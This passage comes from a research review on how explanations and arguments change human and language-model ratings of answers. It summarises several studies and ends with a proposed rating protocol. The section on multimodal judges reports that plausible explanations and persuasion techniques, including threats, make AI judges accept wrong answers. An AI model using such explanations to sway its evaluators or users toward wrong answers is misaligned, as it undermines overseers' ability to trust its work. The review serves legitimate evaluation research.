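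They then tested whether the explanations helped with new questions. Some of these rephrased the original question, some reversed its answer, and others needed similar reasoning. For example, a reader who learns that the Kremlin covers 68 acres and Disneyland 85 can work out that the Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland. The reader can also answer the reversed question of whether the Kremlin is bigger.

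Useful explanations improved people's answers to new questions, while explanations that were not useful often made those answers worse. Human-written explanations helped the most. An explanation's usefulness was only weakly correlated with the model's accuracy and with the explanation's similarity to a human rationale (overall correlations below 0.06).

This method would suit reasons for rejecting an option, because a new question can make that option correct. A good reason against "roof" should help people answer such a question more than the reason for "air" does.

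### Arguing for the right answer

Most of these ratings come from people who have already read the explanation. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured how reading it affects their judgement. They took the gold answer and one wrong answer from each of 100 questions, 50 from CommonsenseQA and 50 about social situations. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer.

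One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the gold answer is "bedroom". GPT-4o argues for this answer on the grounds that bedrooms are private and quiet, and against it on the grounds that many people share them. Both arguments contain only what most adults already know.

People rated each answer's plausibility from 1 to 5 after reading one or both arguments. The ratings without arguments came from the researchers' 2024 study. Seventeen language models rated the same answers. The table shows average ratings for the CommonsenseQA questions.

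| Argument shown | Gold answer, people | Wrong answer, people | Gold answer, OpenAI models | Wrong answer, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 2.41 | 4.30 | 2.24 |
| For | 3.91 | 2.86 | 4.55 | 3.27 |
| Against | 3.28 | 1.96 | 2.56 | 1.48 |
| Both | 3.70 | 2.24 | 3.76 | 2.49 |

Opposing arguments lowered every rating. Supporting arguments raised nearly all of them, but people found the gold answer less plausible after reading an argument for it. This also happened on the social questions, where the rating fell by 0.26. It did not happen with the models, either from OpenAI or elsewhere.

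Palta and colleagues suggest that the argument made the answer seem less plausible. People expect others to say no more than they need to, so arguing that something obvious is plausible may imply that it is only plausible. For example, if someone takes two sentences to defend the claim that a frisbee in play is in the air, a reader may start to doubt it.

These changes may be partly due to differences between the raters. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, and the later raters may have been more reluctant to use the ends of the scale. That would lower high ratings and raise low ones, and here the ratings of gold answers fell by 0.44 while those of wrong answers rose by 0.45. But it wouldn't explain why opposing arguments pushed the ratings of wrong answers even lower. Asking new raters to judge the answers without arguments would show how much of the fall in gold answers'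 ratings was caused by the arguments.

The arguments made people worse at telling the gold answer from the wrong one. Without any argument, they rated the gold answer 1.94 points higher. The gap shrank to 1.05 points when each answer came with an argument for it, to 1.32 with an argument against it, and to 1.46 with both.

This matters for any study that shows raters a full set of reasons. If a model chose "park", its explanation includes a reason against "air", which is the right answer. Arguments against the right answer lowered its rating by more than a point on average, so a rater who reads the model's reason may think "park" was a better choice than it was.

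### Easier to please

Plausible explanations can also mislead language-model judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about pictures, such as charts and medical scans. Each model judged the same answer with and without a supporting explanation.

An explanation could make a judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or just more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory separates the two:

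d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ × [z(W) + z(R)]

W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and R is the share of right answers it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means it is more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. The scores below use the average rejection rates of the 14 judges.

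| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Answer with a plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |

The explanations mostly made the judges more willing to accept answers. The small rise in d′ could be due to chance. Accepting more right answers largely made up for accepting more wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points and would not, on its own, have revealed the judges' greater willingness to accept answers.

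The explanation had this effect only when it supported the answer. Empty filler made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. The 41 persuasion techniques tested, which included threats, worked no better on average than a plain explanation.

Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although explanations swayed Luna on another set of questions. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) likewise found that weak judges often accepted wrong answers with fluent reasoning, while strong judges used the reasoning as evidence to some extent, but it still sometimes misled them.

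### Reasons on both sides

If a one-sided explanation makes people too willing to accept an answer, also giving them the case against it might help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with 125 people who had finished high school. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

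There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
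|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |

False trust, as Palod and colleagues define it, was highest when people saw no explanation, although the paper concludes that reasoning and one-sided explanations increase it. An argument for the answer led people to accept more wrong answers (58.0% instead of 54.2%), but it increased their acceptance of right answers by more, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell.

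They also describe the two-sided explanation as the only one that helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. In the table, the summary also did both, and so did the full reasoning, by a small margin. The two-sided explanation had the best figures for wrong answers, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% amounts to about seven judgements and could easily be chance.

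The participants' ratings were a poor guide to what helped them. They rated the argument for the answer helpful in 83.0% of cases and the full reasoning in only 56.5%, yet they judged 58.3% of answers correctly with the argument and 60.4% with the full reasoning. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful.

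Other experiments also give mixed results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations slightly improved how well people used an AI system's advice, but did not help them tell good advice from bad. People overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, reports that explanations that set out the relevant evidence did not make people rely more on wrong advice. It suggests this is because specific evidence makes flaws easier to notice. If so, that is a reason to ask models for specific reasons when they reject an option.

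### A fairer way to collect ratings

Unless researchers record a rater's own answer first, they can't tell whether an explanation changed the rater's mind or the rater already agreed with it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) records people's first choices and counts how often they switch. When the AI system's suggestion was wrong, text explanations led people with no experience of AI to switch to it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for experienced users.

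A judge that answers the question first may still be persuaded to accept a wrong answer. Cai and colleagues selected easy questions, which their model judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time on their own. Persuasive explanations still lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to solve the question before giving a verdict helped on average, but not equally for every model.

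**Knowing who wrote a text can change how it is rated.** *The human-authorship halo* (2025) cites experiments in which people gave identical articles lower ratings for competence and trustworthiness when they were labelled as machine-written. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that naming an author also shifts models' ratings, usually slightly and not always in the same direction. Removing the name may not be enough to hide the author, because clumsy grammar can suggest that a human wrote the explanation. Brassard and colleagues had GPT-3.5 polish some of the CoS-E explanations without adding information. The share that raters called well written rose from 34% to 72%, but the average overall rating rose only from 1.89 to 2.06 stars.

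In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), both people and models tended to rate longer explanations higher (correlations of 0.46 and 0.51, respectively). Length may not have been the cause, since longer texts can contain more useful information, and Palta and colleagues found that the length of an argument had little to do with how far it moved a rating. The simplest way to control for length is to give human and model authors the same word limit for each reason. Cutting explanations afterwards might remove the part that dealt with "roof".

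**Rate reasons for choosing and rejecting separately.** Raters should see the chosen and rejected options beside each reason, which the workers in the GPT-3 comparison could not do. For the model that chose "park", a rating session could go like this:

1. The rater sees the frisbee question with its options in random order and chooses an answer.
2. The rater learns that someone chose "park", without learning who, and rates how plausible each option is.
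3. The rater reads the reason for "park" and judges whether it is true and whether it supports that option.
4. The rater reads each rejection on its own and judges whether it is true, whether it counts against that option, and whether it names a difference from "park".
5. The rater scores the plausibility of every option again.

Some raters should do the fourth step before the third, in case the reason for "park" affects how they judge the rejections. A comparison group should rate the options twice without reading any reasons, because people may change their ratings anyway. If the rating for "air" falls further among those who read the reasons than in the comparison group, the explanation has led them away from the right answer, even if they rated the explanation highly.
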